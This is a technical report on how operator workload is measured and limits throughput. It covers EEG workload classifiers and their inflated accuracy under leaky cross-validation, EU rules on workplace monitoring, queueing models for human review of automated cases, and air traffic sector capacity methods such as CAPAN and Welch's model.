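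A random split makes the test easy for the classifier because brain recordings drift. Electrodes shift slightly, and a nervous volunteer calms down, gets drowsy, then squints as her eyes tire. Neighbouring windows share these conditions, and in most workload experiments they also share a label, because each level of difficulty lasts for minutes. The classifier can then label a window by recognising which stretch of the recording it came from, without having learned anything about workload. If software randomly puts 70% of the windows from a long recording into the training set, there is a 91% chance that at least one of a test window's two immediate neighbours is in that set.

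White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, investigated how much this matters. In one test, they took recordings of people in different emotional states and gave half of the blocks random labels. Accuracy didn't drop when windows from the same block could appear in both the training and test sets, so the classifiers had evidently been recognising blocks rather than emotional states.

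Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, describe that test and did a larger comparison on workload. They used three sets of EEG recordings, 74 people in all, from the n-back task. In this task, people watch a stream of letters or numbers and judge whether each one matches the one that came *n* places earlier, which gets harder as *n* grows. The classifiers had to tell an easier version from a harder one, so guessing would give about 50%. Schroeder and colleagues cut the recordings into two-second windows that didn't overlap, and split the same data in four ways. These are the average accuracies of the simplest of their four classifiers and of the one that adapts most to its training data:

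| How they split the data | Simplest classifier | Most adaptable classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the first block, test on later ones | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Leave out one whole block at a time | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Ten segments, ignoring the blocks | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Ten segments after shuffling all windows | 66.0% | 85.2% |

Participants' brain activity was the same in the top and bottom rows. Part of the gain could come from having more training data, but probably not much, since going from one training block to two made no significant difference. Ignoring the blocks was enough to cause most of the inflation, and Schroeder and colleagues were surprised by how little the shuffling added.

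The choice of split can also change which classifier looks best. When the task was to distinguish the two hardest versions, the most adaptable classifier beat one rival in the tests that ignored the blocks but lost to it in the strictest test. Researchers who use an easy test may therefore pick the wrong classifier. Readers often can't check how the data were split, either. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review in which 93% of studies named their validation method but only 25% gave specific details of the split.

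The three-electrode study has another problem that no split between training and test data can fix. Every controller worked through the scenarios in the same order: rest, then 21 aircraft with debris on the runway, then 30 aircraft, then 6, then 21 without debris. Each scenario was a single half-hour block, so workload was completely tied to time. A classifier that detected how long the cap had been on would also get the workload right. Testing on people left out of the training data wouldn't help if everyone gets drowsy at about the same rate. Li and colleagues chose this order because it made the brain recordings easiest to tell apart in a pilot experiment, even though the question was how easily workload can be told from brain recordings.

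Their own results also hint at this. At an earlier stage, they gave the same feature, the combined power of four rhythms, to a simpler kind of classifier, which distinguished rest from work with only 86% accuracy. The final model was a decision tree that applies up to ten yes-or-no tests in a row. It can therefore sort windows into as many as 1,024 groups, which leaves plenty of room to memorise blocks. Shao and colleagues also used the simpler kind of classifier in the 16-controller experiment, where the best single electrode reached 57.5% accuracy on four levels of load, against 25% for guessing. The three electrodes may well carry some information about workload, but the near-perfect scores don't show how much.

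### A new day and a new person

Another team led from the same university in Nanjing has since published a much less favourable result. In *ProtoGIB-Workload*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight air traffic controllers in five simulated scenarios, from rest to handling an emergency, and also used two public sets of recordings. They tested 13 classifiers in two ways. First, they trained each classifier on the first 70% of a person's data and tested it on the last 10%. Second, they trained it on everyone except one person and tested it on that person. The table gives the accuracy of their own classifier, which ranked first in every test. The figures for guessing assume that all categories are equally common.

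| What the classifier had to distinguish | People | Guessing | Same person | New person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest from multitasking | 48 | 50% | 96.1% | 80.8% |
| Rest from mental arithmetic | 36 | 50% | 87.5% | 74.9% |
| Five levels of air traffic work | 8 | 20% | 81.9% | 29.3% |

On controllers whose data was not used in training, the best classifier was right less than a third of the time, and the other 12 scored between 20% and 26%. The 81.9% figure may be inflated, because the test data came from the same session as the training data. Results on the two public datasets look better, but the task was easier. It was to tell whether a controller was working or resting, which a supervisor can do without EEG.

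Zhang and colleagues designed their classifier to work on people it had not been trained on. The pattern of connections between signals at different electrodes depends partly on the person, and is often more alike for one person doing two tasks than for two people doing the same task. Their program penalises patterns that identify the person and favours those shared by people under the same load. This raised the score, which weights all categories equally, by about 6 percentage points on the public data and 3 on the controllers. They attribute the poor result on the controllers to the small sample, and seven people is indeed very few to learn from.

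This seems to contradict Radüntz and colleagues, whose index responded to traffic in new people. But they had trained it on 54 people, gave each participant a personal baseline, and averaged over minutes and over groups, whereas Zhang and colleagues required a correct estimate for every second. An index can rise with traffic on average and still be wrong for most seconds of any one person's shift.

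Results for related mental states follow the same pattern. *Practical flow state detection* (2026) describes a portable headband for detecting flow, or absorption in a task. Accuracy was 97% when the data were split at random and at most 82.75% on people left out of the training data, and it varied widely between people.

There is less evidence about how well classifiers work on days they weren't trained on. In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026), classifiers used passengers' EEG to detect whether they perceived danger. All of them did worse on a session from a different day, with balanced accuracies from 0.54 to 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The study tested danger perception rather than workload, but the recordings drift for the same reasons.

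An older experiment on air traffic tasks was more encouraging. As Radüntz and colleagues report, Aricò and colleagues tested 12 trainee controllers on two consecutive days and again nine days later. A classifier that used only the most relevant 5% of the features stayed stable across the sessions. They explained that a classifier with fewer features is less likely to learn patterns specific to one day, which fits what Schroeder and colleagues later found about adaptable classifiers. The classifier still needed initial data from each trainee.

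Even 80% accuracy would be a poor basis for an alarm if overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded for 20 minutes out of 1,000, and an index is right 80% of the time whether she is overloaded or not. It would catch 16 of the 20 overloaded minutes but raise a false alarm in 196 of the other 980, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real. If the index switched on automation to help her, as such indices have in some trials, it would usually do so when she wasn't overloaded.

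### Sensors at work

A workload index must be accurate to be useful in a control room, but controllers must also be willing to wear the sensors. Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, propose four phases for moving from the laboratory to the control room. One co-author has worked as a ground and tower controller. The paper is a plan and reports no measurements.

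Testing would begin with members of the public playing a simple computer game, such as a 1985 air traffic game in which aircraft have to stay three miles or a thousand feet apart. Volunteers are easy to find for this, and the game's rules provide a performance score to compare with the sensor readings. The next phases would use a custom program or basic trainer that reproduces the core of the job, then a full simulator. Tests at the real workplace would come last because they can disrupt the work and may need certification. Along the way, the researchers would drop any sensor that proves irrelevant or duplicates an easier one. Controllers would then get a light, finished device, since bulky prototypes that offer little in return put people off.

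The order makes sense for cost and comfort, but it puts accuracy at risk because classifiers transfer badly between people. A sensor that adds nothing when students play a game might be the one that works for experienced controllers, but the researchers would already have discarded it. They would need to repeat at least some of the selection with the people who will wear the equipment.

Grzeszczuk and colleagues recognise that staff may fear that the tool will be used to evaluate and remove them. They suggest introducing it gradually and openly, and using the findings to make changes that staff will notice, such as a better workstation layout based on where people look. This would probably help, but a controller who believes that her manager wants the data only for safety may still wonder what the next manager will do with it.

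Consent gives employees weak protection. The participants in the 2020 simulator study gave written consent, and an ethics committee restricted access to their data. But an employee who is asked to wear a cap on every shift might face consequences if she refuses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be freely given, and because of this risk, European data protection authorities generally don't regard employees' consent as free. An employer would normally need another legal basis, and would have to meet stricter conditions if the recordings count as health data. The regulation also limits reuse, so an employer who collects data to prevent overload can't simply use it later to decide on promotions.

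Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, a term broad enough to cover physiological signals, and lists examples such as happiness, anger and embarrassment. It excludes the detection of physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

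Mental workload is on neither list. An index that measures only a controller's workload probably falls outside the ban, since workload is closer to fatigue than to anger, though a court could disagree. A program that used the same electrodes to estimate her frustration, one of the six TLX scales, would be much closer to what the Act forbids. Asking her to rate her frustration on a form wouldn't raise this problem, because no AI system would be inferring it from her body. An air traffic service that wanted to detect fear or anger could try to rely on the safety exception, but the European Commission interprets that exception narrowly in its guidelines, which exclude general monitoring of stress levels at work.

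So the ban doesn't stop an employer from judging staff by a workload score. However, the Act lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk uses, once they apply, include human oversight and telling workers in advance. Neither duty ensures that the score is correct. Radüntz and colleagues warned that as such systems become easier to get, laypeople may interpret the values uncritically, and that includes managers reading a dashboard. A controller whose brain signals differ from those of the people the classifier was trained on could score high every day without being any busier than her colleagues.

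## How human handling time limits throughput

If automation passes some of its cases to people, then in the long run it can't complete cases faster than those people settle their share. Four numbers determine this limit: the number of operators (*c*), the highest utilisation they are allowed to reach (*u*), the escalation rate (*p*) and the mean handling time (*s*). In every second of the clock, the operators together can provide *c* × *u* seconds of work. An average case uses up *p* × *s* seconds, because only a fraction *p* of cases reaches a person at all. Dividing one by the other gives the limit:

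throughput ≤ *c* × *u* / (*p* × *s*)

In an invented example, one operator has a utilisation cap of 70%, an escalation rate of 5% and a mean handling time of 60 seconds. She can work for 2,520 seconds in an hour, enough for 42 cases. Since those 42 are 5% of the total, the system can complete 840 cases an hour, compared with 42 if she had to approve every case.

Halving the escalation rate would double the limit to 1,680, but only if the remaining cases took no longer on average. They probably will take longer, because software can usually take over the easy cases first. Suppose half of the operator's cases took 20 seconds and the other half took 100. If the software handles all the short ones, the escalation rate falls to 2.5%, but the mean handling time rises to 100 seconds and the limit only rises to 1,008. If the long cases now take her 120 seconds each, twice the old average, the limit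 is back at 840. They could take her longer even if they are no harder than before, because she gets less practice and knows less about what led up to each one.

The formula also leaves out time spent watching the system between cases. If watching takes 20% of her time, the share left for handling cases falls from 70% to 50%, and the limit drops from 840 to 600.

### Waiting times and the utilisation cap

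An operator can't be busy 100% of the time without long delays, because cases arrive irregularly and she can't save idle minutes for later. Queueing theory describes how these delays grow. *Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues* (Siew, 2011), a thesis on managing people's workload, traces the theory to telephone traffic, on which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1909.

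The simplest queue with random arrivals has one operator, who takes cases one at a time in order of arrival and always works at the same speed. Cases arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, and each stays in the queue until the operator takes it. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones.

A new case has to wait for all the cases ahead of it, each of which needs *s* seconds on average. (With an exponential distribution, this is true even of the case she has already started.) The average number of cases present is the arrival rate, *u* / *s*, multiplied by the average time a case spends waiting and being handled. If the mean wait is *W*, then *W* = (*u* / *s*) × (*W* + *s*) × *s*, which simplifies to:

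*W* = *u* × *s* / (1 − *u*)

The table applies this to the invented operator, who takes 60 seconds per case and sees 5% of all cases.

| Utilisation | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 5 minutes | Throughput per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 seconds | 4% | 600 |
| 70% | 140 seconds | 16% | 840 |
| 80% | 240 seconds | 29% | 960 |
| 90% | 540 seconds | 55% | 1,080 |

Raising utilization from 80% to 90% adds 120 cases an hour and more than doubles the wait. At 100%, the queue has no stable length and the average wait keeps growing. Whether a row of the table is safe depends on how long a case can wait. If at most 5% of cases may wait more than five minutes, the cap on utilization has to be about 53%, which allows about 630 cases an hour.

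These delays occur because handling times and the gaps between arrivals vary. If every case took exactly 60 seconds, the mean wait at 70% utilisation would be 70 seconds instead of 140, and if cases also arrived at regular intervals, none would wait. A second operator helps more than the throughput formula implies. When two operators share one queue and each is busy 70% of the time, the mean wait is 58 seconds, because a case waits only if both are busy. A larger team can therefore run closer to full utilisation, as long as any member can handle any case.

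Bursts of demand make delays much longer. The model assumes that cases arrive independently, but a storm or a software fault can produce many at once. At 70% utilisation, the operator can handle only 0.3 extra cases a minute. If a fault sends her 15 extra cases, she will need about 50 minutes to clear them, or two and a half hours at 90% utilisation. A cap on average daily utilisation gives little protection against bursts, so planners also have to look at the worst hour.

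### When the operator's speed depends on her load

People don't work at a constant speed. In *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, Savla and Frazzoli (2009) proposed a model in which handling time depends on how busy the operator has recently been. One use they had in mind was supervising drones.

In one model, the operator's state is a number *x* between 0 and 1, which rises towards 1 while she works and falls towards 0 while she is idle. Its rate of change is (*b* − *x*) / *τ*, where *b* is 1 when she is busy and 0 when she isn't, and *τ* (tau) sets how long past work affects *x*. With *τ* at five minutes, an operator who starts at 0.5 and works for five minutes without a break reaches 0.82. The value of *x* at the start of a task determines how long the task takes. In the model's main example, the graph of task time against *x* is U-shaped, so she is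 slow after a long idle spell, fastest at a moderate level of activity, and slow again after a long unbroken stretch of work.

Savla and Frazzoli base the curve on the disputed Yerkes-Dodson law and support it with data from people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles. In a 2011 conference paper, *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, they use a curve from that experiment, in which handling time in seconds is 229*x*² − 267*x* + 99. Handling time is 99 seconds for an operator who has been idle (*x* = 0), falls to a minimum of 21 seconds at *x* = 0.58, and rises to 61 seconds for one who never stops (*x* = 1). They call the experiment a "loose experimental justification" of the model. Part of the rise above *x* = 0.58 could be an artefact, because anyone who is slow for some other reason will also be busy for more of the time.

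Under their rule for releasing tasks, the software gives the operator her next task only when she has finished the last one and *x* is at or below a fixed threshold. Until then the task waits, and the software never discards one. Making the operator rest while tasks accumulate can raise throughput.

The following arithmetic uses their curve but doesn't come from their papers. It assumes *τ* is very long, so *x* is practically the same as utilisation. An operator who never rests takes 61 seconds per task and completes 59 an hour. If the software keeps her *x* at about 0.66, she spends about 22 seconds on each task, rests for about 12 seconds before the next, and completes 105 an hour.

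Suppose 80 tasks arrive every hour, one every 45 seconds. In normal conditions she copes easily, at about 50% utilisation. But a large enough burst leaves her with a backlog, so she works without a break and slows down until each task takes 61 seconds. The backlog then grows by 21 tasks an hour, even though the burst is over. With the release rule, she would clear 105 an hour and catch up. Savla and Frazzoli's analysis contains a tipping point of this kind, after which the operator doesn't return to her normal state unless the software holds tasks back.

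Savla and Frazzoli prove that no other release rule can sustain a higher arrival rate if the tasks are identical and arrive at regular intervals. They first consider a cycle in which the operator does one task and then rests until *x* returns to its starting value, and they set the threshold at the starting value that gives the shortest cycle. They then show how to rearrange any longer sequence of work and rest that returns *x* to its starting value into single-task cycles. None of these can be shorter than the shortest cycle, so the longer sequence can't complete tasks at a higher rate.

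A second result in the 2011 paper is harder to believe. If the average amount of work per task stays the same, throughput rises when tasks vary in size, so dividing a large job into equal parts would be the worst way to split it. In the paper's most extreme example, one task in 200 would take over an hour even at the operator's best speed. The model sets her speed when she starts a task and keeps it constant, so she would finish that hour as fresh as she began it. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of such models, describes an alternative in which speed keeps changing during the task. Until someone shows that the result holds under that assumption, it is not a good reason to give operators very uneven work.

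Frazzoli and Savla (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, still described their evidence from people as preliminary. Siew tested the rule on 26 volunteers, who answered multiple-choice word-analogy questions for up to 45 minutes. The software first used thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in turn, then chose a threshold for each person based on how their speed or errors had varied. It could choose one for only 16 people. For 13 of them it tried to reduce handling time, which was on average 20% shorter with the chosen threshold than with 0.8.

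This is weak support for the rule. Siew had no period without control and used the 0.8 threshold as a substitute. The chosen threshold always came last, when volunteers were more practised but also more tired. Nine of the 13 had been faster in the earlier period with a threshold of 0.7. Volunteers disliked the waiting, and many started to spend longer on each question in the hope of a shorter wait afterwards. That made the waits longer, because the software counted the extra time as work.

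### Speed against accuracy

The error rate rose for 10 of the 13 volunteers whose handling time the software was trying to reduce. If Siew's figures are fractions, as they are in a neighbouring table, the average increase was 11 percentage points. Siew therefore argues for measuring *useful throughput*, the number of tasks completed correctly per unit of time. In a hypothetical example, someone who cuts her time per question from 15 to 12 seconds answers 300 questions an hour instead of 240. If her error rate also rises from 20% to 31%, she gets 207 right instead of 192. She answers 25% more questions but gets only 8% more right, and almost twice as many wrong.

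Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, modelled this trade-off for people searching camera feeds. In their model, the chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, climbing steeply around a critical time and then levelling off. They proved that an operator with a fixed amount of time for a set of identical cases should divide it equally among some of them and spend none on the rest.

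Suppose she has ten minutes for 30 camera feeds. The chance that she spots a target is 12% after 20 seconds, 50% after 30, 88% after 40 and 99.8% after 60. (These invented figures follow one of the curves that Srivastava and colleagues use.)

| Feeds she examines | Seconds for each | Expected correct | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 3.6 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 30 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 40 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
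| 10 | 60 | 10.0 | almost 0 |

Examining 15 feeds gives the most correct decisions, and trying to examine all 30 is by far the worst choice. When Srivastava and colleagues add a penalty for delay, the best time per case shrinks to a certain point as the penalty rises, then drops to zero, because a hurried look no longer helps enough to justify delaying the other cases.

Their model rewards correct decisions but doesn't penalize wrong ones, and it covers missed targets but not false alarms. If a miss could kill someone, 10 careful decisions might be better than 15 quicker ones, though somebody would still have to deal with the other 20 feeds. An air traffic controller, for example, can't skip two converging aircraft just because the queue is long.

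The model is more useful for safety when the required accuracy is set first, an option Srivastava and colleagues also mention. On the same invented curve, an operator needs 41 seconds to be right 90% of the time, 53 seconds for 99% and 65 seconds for 99.9%. With a utilisation cap of 70% and an escalation rate of 5%, the throughput limit is about 1,230 cases an hour at 90% accuracy, 950 at 99% and 780 at 99.9%, so a limit stated without an error rate is ambiguous.

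The later paper *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) combines load and accuracy in one model, where handling time depends on both the operator's mental state and how thoroughly she does the task.

### Planning, warning and task release

A service can use a workload measure to set a planning limit, warn of overload or control the release of tasks. A measure good enough for one of these uses may be unfit for another.

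A planning limit is the most traffic or the most vehicles an operator should be given, and managers set it days or months ahead. That leaves enough time to use TLX ratings, which are collected after the work. Managers can average measurements over many people and sessions, so random errors largely cancel out. Consistent bias is a bigger problem, for example if everyone in the trials was unusually skilled.

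A warning has to predict correctly that one particular person will be overloaded within the next few minutes, and because overload is rare, most alarms may be false. But a supervisor can look at the traffic and talk to the controller before acting, so a false alarm only takes up some attention and reduces trust somewhat.

Task release usually has no such check. The software uses the measure to decide when to give the operator her next task, which changes the workload it measures next. Savla and Frazzoli's *x* needs no body sensors, because the software can calculate it from a log of when each task starts and ends. However, it treats an operator who is still worrying about the last case as resting. Siew's volunteers also showed that people change their behaviour when software controls their pace. Above all, holding tasks back is safe only if they can wait. A routine inspection image can wait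 ten minutes, but an aircraft that has already entered the sector needs the controller's attention immediately, whatever her *x* is.

### When the operator isn't the limit

The formula gives an upper limit, which the system may never reach. If the hypothetical operator could support 840 cases an hour but only 500 arrive, she is busy about 42% of the time. Training her to work twice as fast would shorten waits but leave throughput at 500 cases an hour.

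Cummings, How and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, studied people who each supervised four simulated vehicles in ten-minute missions to find, track and destroy targets. Software planned the routes and regularly proposed new schedules. The researchers compared nine people who reviewed the proposals when prompted with an operator who accepted every one. The nine found up to 50% more targets, but had no measurable effect on how well the vehicles tracked targets or how many hostile targets they destroyed. Their average utilisation, excluding time spent monitoring, was 44%. Earlier research cited in the paper found that performance can drop when utilisation exceeds 70%. So these operators seem to have contributed judgement about where to search, and working faster would probably have added little. The result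 may not apply to everyone, because the nine were the best performers among 31 participants.

Adding operators tests more directly whether human handling time limits throughput. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people search a simulated site for explosives, either alone or in pairs, with the same robots. If the operator were the only limit, a pair should find twice as much. In 20 minutes, people working alone with six robots found 5 bombs on average and pairs found about 7. In a harder version with 14 robots, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5. Whetten and colleagues attribute the bomb result to *task saturation*, meaning that with only five buildings to search, more robots didn't make the search much faster. The mines became harder to find as the search went on, because most were near the entrances and people cleared those first.

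Pairs did have more spare capacity. In the harder version, each member answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported less time pressure. Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to test how spare capacity affects total output. Output was highest when an operator managed half as many robots as she could have (half her maximum fan-out), because she could return to each robot before its performance had run down. The figure of one half depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that a robot's performance falls steadily whenever she leaves it alone and that switching between robots carries no penalty.

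## Air traffic control: turning workload into a sector limit

A controller can't postpone dealing with an aircraft already in her sector, so air traffic services try to stop excess traffic before it gets there, mostly by keeping aircraft on the ground. To do this, they need a limit for each sector before the day's traffic arrives, and they usually calculate it from how long the controller's tasks take.

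In Europe, the service responsible for a sector sets the number of flights that can enter it per hour and reports that number to EUROCONTROL, which coordinates traffic across the continent. If more flights plan to enter, some get later take-off slots. *Q&A Airspace Capacity* (2025), from a workshop held by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives the example of a slot that delays take-off by 15 minutes. The aircraft waits at the gate, and EUROCONTROL attributes the delay to the airspace whose limit caused it, which may be two countries away.

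When demand is close to the limit, a small change in the limit has a large effect on delay. In an invented example, a sector can take 45 flights an hour. For two hours, 50 flights an hour plan to enter, and then demand falls to 35 an hour. Ten flights are waiting at the end of the second hour, and the backlog takes another hour to clear. The total delay is 900 minutes, or nearly 7 minutes for each of the 135 flights. A limit of 47 would halve the total to 450 minutes.

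*Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) puts airlines' delay costs at between €1.3 billion and €1.9 billion a year. That estimate is more than twenty years old and doesn't separate delays due to sector limits from those due to bad weather or controller shortages.

### CAPAN and its 42 minutes

EUROCONTROL can calculate a sector's capacity with a method called CAPAN. As Russo explains in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, software runs a sample of real flight plans through a model of the airspace. When an event requires a controller, the software adds tasks to that controller's list, each with a standard duration in seconds. The tasks fall into five groups: managing flight data, searching for conflicts, coordinating with other controllers, routine radio calls and radar work.

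In Russo's example, an Airbus from Athens to Milan crosses two sectors and has to descend from 38,000 to 34,000 feet. In each sector, controllers have to handle the flight's details, check its path for conflicts, and answer the pilot's first and last calls. The descent adds two tasks, giving the clearance and checking that the aircraft has reached 34,000 feet.

The software adds up the time each controller spends on such tasks in an hour. EUROCONTROL calls the result "workload", but it is an estimate of utilisation. The sector reaches its capacity when a controller is busy for 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes.

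| Share of the hour | Recorded working time | CAPAN's description |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 42 minutes or more | Overload |
| 54–69% | 32–41 minutes | Heavy load |
| 30–53% | 18–31 minutes | Medium load |
| 18–29% | 11–17 minutes | Light load |
| 0–17% | 0–10 minutes | Very light load |

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the limit depends on the kind of traffic. Flynn and colleagues allow 43 seconds of routine work for each flight, 15 seconds for each climb or descent, 70 seconds for each conflict between crossing aircraft, and 10 seconds for each conflict between aircraft on the same or opposite tracks. In an invented hour with 40 flights, 20 climbs or descents, 7 crossing conflicts and one conflict on the same track, the work takes 2,520 seconds. That is exactly the 42 minutes allowed, so the limit for this traffic is 40 flights an hour. If all the flights stayed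 level and none conflicted, the controller could handle 58.

In the full method, EUROCONTROL runs the simulation several times with random changes to entry times and aircraft performance. Analysts can then add or remove flights until the busiest hour just reaches 70%. Or they can plot the work in each hour against the number of flights that entered, draw a curve through the points and find where it crosses 70%. The second way usually gives a higher capacity because the curve averages over easy and hard traffic, while the busiest hour often has the most complicated traffic.

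The points can be widely scattered. In one sector run from Maastricht, Flynn and colleagues found that anywhere from 29 to 51 flights could produce 50–55% workload. They argue that controllers have a duty to be pessimistic, and propose fitting the curve only to the harder cases. For this sector, that reduced the estimate from 51 flights an hour to 47 or 42, depending on how they selected the cases. CAPAN's figure was 44, and the declared limit was 45.

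For most of the Maastricht sectors, CAPAN's figure was within three flights of the declared limit. The largest differences were in two sectors, where CAPAN gave 42 against a declared 33 and 45 against a declared 50. Flynn and colleagues count an estimate as more accurate if it is closer to the declared limit, but the declared limit may also be wrong. They don't compare the estimates with controllers' errors or with how often aircraft came too close, which would be a better test of safety.

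### What a percentage leaves out

Russo says the remaining 30% of the hour covers recovery time and work that the software can't tie to a single event, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. EUROCONTROL arrived at 70% when it ran the first CAPAN studies alongside several real-time simulations, in which controllers handle simulated traffic as it develops. During these studies, it also fine-tuned the rules that turn events into tasks. Neither Russo nor Flynn and colleagues report how many controllers took part, or how many of them were already overloaded at 65%.

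The 70% threshold therefore applies only to workload measured with CAPAN's list of tasks. In one hour, a controller might spend 40 minutes on radio calls, flight data and conflicts, and another 8 minutes monitoring the screen. For the same work, she would count as 67% busy if the list omits monitoring and 80% busy if it includes it. A limit of 70% on one list could be stricter or looser than a limit of 80% on another.

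This may explain some of the differences between countries. According to a participant in the ICAO workshop, Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60%, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, uses 90%. Vern Payne, answering for the FAA, said that its controllers have highly automated systems for jobs such as coordinating flight plans, which leaves them more time to keep aircraft apart.

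His argument works if the automation reduces the work that the model doesn't count, because a smaller reserve may then be enough. If it reduces the time spent on the listed tasks, the FAA should already have shortened their standard times, and raising the threshold as well would count the same benefit twice. When asked how the FAA had chosen 90%, Payne mentioned statistical analysis of the types of operation and the sophistication of the automation, but gave no figures. A controller who is busy for 90% of an hour has only six minutes left for everything else, so what the other 54 minutes include matters a great deal.

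### Monitor Alert's 36 seconds

The FAA also has a much simpler rule, Monitor Alert, which warns traffic managers that a sector may become overloaded. Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, gives the version from a 2010 FAA order. The limit applies to the number of aircraft in the sector at one moment and depends only on their average crossing time. It is 5 aircraft for a crossing time of 3 minutes, 10 for 6 minutes, 17 for 10 minutes, and 18 for 11 minutes or more. Managers can adjust the limit by up to three aircraft either way.

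Below the cap, each of these limits equals the crossing time divided by 36 seconds, rounded to a whole number. Payne confirmed at the ICAO workshop that the FAA's early model had assumed 36 seconds of work per aircraft, a figure that came from observers sitting behind controllers with stopwatches. If each aircraft does take 36 seconds of a controller's time, a controller working at the limit would be busy about 100% of the time. But a sector often has two controllers, and the count may stay that high for only a minute or two.

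Since the limit rises in proportion to the crossing time, the rule treats all the work as if it came from aircraft entering and leaving. Welch worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the FAA sponsored his study. He wanted a model that could show what kind of work limits traffic and would therefore be worth automating.

### Welch's three loads

Welch divides the work into handoffs between sectors, recurring work and conflicts. Recurring work includes monitoring, spacing aircraft out and steering them, and it continues for as long as they are in the sector. As in the general formula for throughput, each load is the rate at which tasks arise multiplied by the time they take. The sector is at capacity when the three loads add up to 80% of the controllers' time:

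*τt* × *N* / *T* + *τr* × *N* / *P* + *B* × *N* × (*N* + 1) / *Q* = 0.8

- *N* is the number of aircraft in the sector at one moment.
- *T* is the average time they take to cross it, in seconds.
- *τt* is the time the controllers spend on the two handoffs of each aircraft, in and out.
- *P* is the period in which recurring tasks come round again, which Welch arbitrarily sets at 600 seconds.
- *τr* is the time they spend on recurring tasks for each aircraft in that period.
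- *Q* is the sector's volume in cubic nautical miles.
- *B* sets how much conflict work a given density of traffic causes.

The number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the traffic and is lower in a larger sector, where the aircraft are more spread out. *B* is twice the product of three distances. The first two are the limits within which a pair of aircraft counts as too close, 7 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The third is how much closer the pair gets while the controllers deal with the conflict, which is the time they need multiplied by the closing speed.

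Climbs and descents add work because controllers can't be sure exactly when an aircraft will reach a given height. Welch therefore multiplies the recurring load by 1 + *kr* × *F*, where *F* is the share of aircraft that change height by more than 2,000 feet and *kr* sets the size of the effect.

He estimated the unknown values from traffic records for 2007, then the busiest year on record in the United States. For each of the 20 control centres in the continental US, he took the ten busiest days and noted the highest number of aircraft in each sector at any moment on each day. This gave him 9,170 sector-days, which he cut to 8,922. He then searched 2.56 million combinations of values for the one that gave capacities closest to these peaks on average, while still exceeding the peak on at least 95% of the sector-days.

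The best combination has a handoff time of 3.2 seconds, a recurring time of 17 seconds, a loss of separation of 1.9 nautical miles per conflict, and a *kr* of 0.44. Average capacity is 17.5 aircraft. With these values, *B* is about 4.4 cubic nautical miles.

This example uses the average crossing time of 872 seconds, assumes all aircraft stay level, and leaves out conflicts at first. Each aircraft then takes up 3.2 / 872 + 17 / 600 = 0.032 of the controllers' time, so capacity is 0.8 / 0.032 = 25.0 aircraft. If every aircraft were climbing or descending, recurring time would rise from 17 to 24.5 seconds and capacity would fall to 18.0 aircraft.

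Halving the handoff time would barely help, but halving the recurring time would raise capacity to about 45 aircraft. Adding conflicts back into the calculation requires assuming a sector volume, and the table uses two. The larger sector could be 78 nautical miles square and 10,000 feet deep, and the smaller one 35 nautical miles square and equally deep. The crossing time is the same throughout, although aircraft would cross the smaller sector much faster. All the capacities are illustrative calculations from Welch's fitted values.

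| Change | No conflicts | 10,000 cubic nautical miles | 2,000 cubic nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Handoff time halved | 26.5 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| Recurring time halved | 44.9 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Loss of separation per conflict halved | – | 21.6 | 15.9 |

Halving recurring work would raise capacity by 79% if there were no conflicts, but it raises capacity by only 37% in the larger sector and 17% in the smaller one because the extra aircraft create conflicts that take up much of the time saved. In the smaller sector, resolving conflicts faster would help more.

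Welch concludes that the best candidates for automation are recurring tasks in most sectors and conflict handling in very small ones. Under Monitor Alert's logic, halving the time for handoffs would double the capacity of any sector below the cap. In Welch's model, the same change would add less than one aircraft to the larger sector in the table, so the two models would justify buying different software.

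### What the traffic records can't show

Welch's average error is 5.87 aircraft, which is large compared with an average capacity of 17.5. He attributes this to the fitting process. The model's capacity estimates have to stay above nearly all of the peaks, but about half of the peaks were well below capacity because demand for the sector was low that day.

The average error therefore doesn't reliably show whether the capacities are right. The ordinary Monitor Alert limits had a smaller error, 4.36, but they exceeded the observed peak on only 88% of sector-days. When Welch refitted Monitor Alert to his own 95% standard, its error rose to 6.76, about one aircraft more than his model's.

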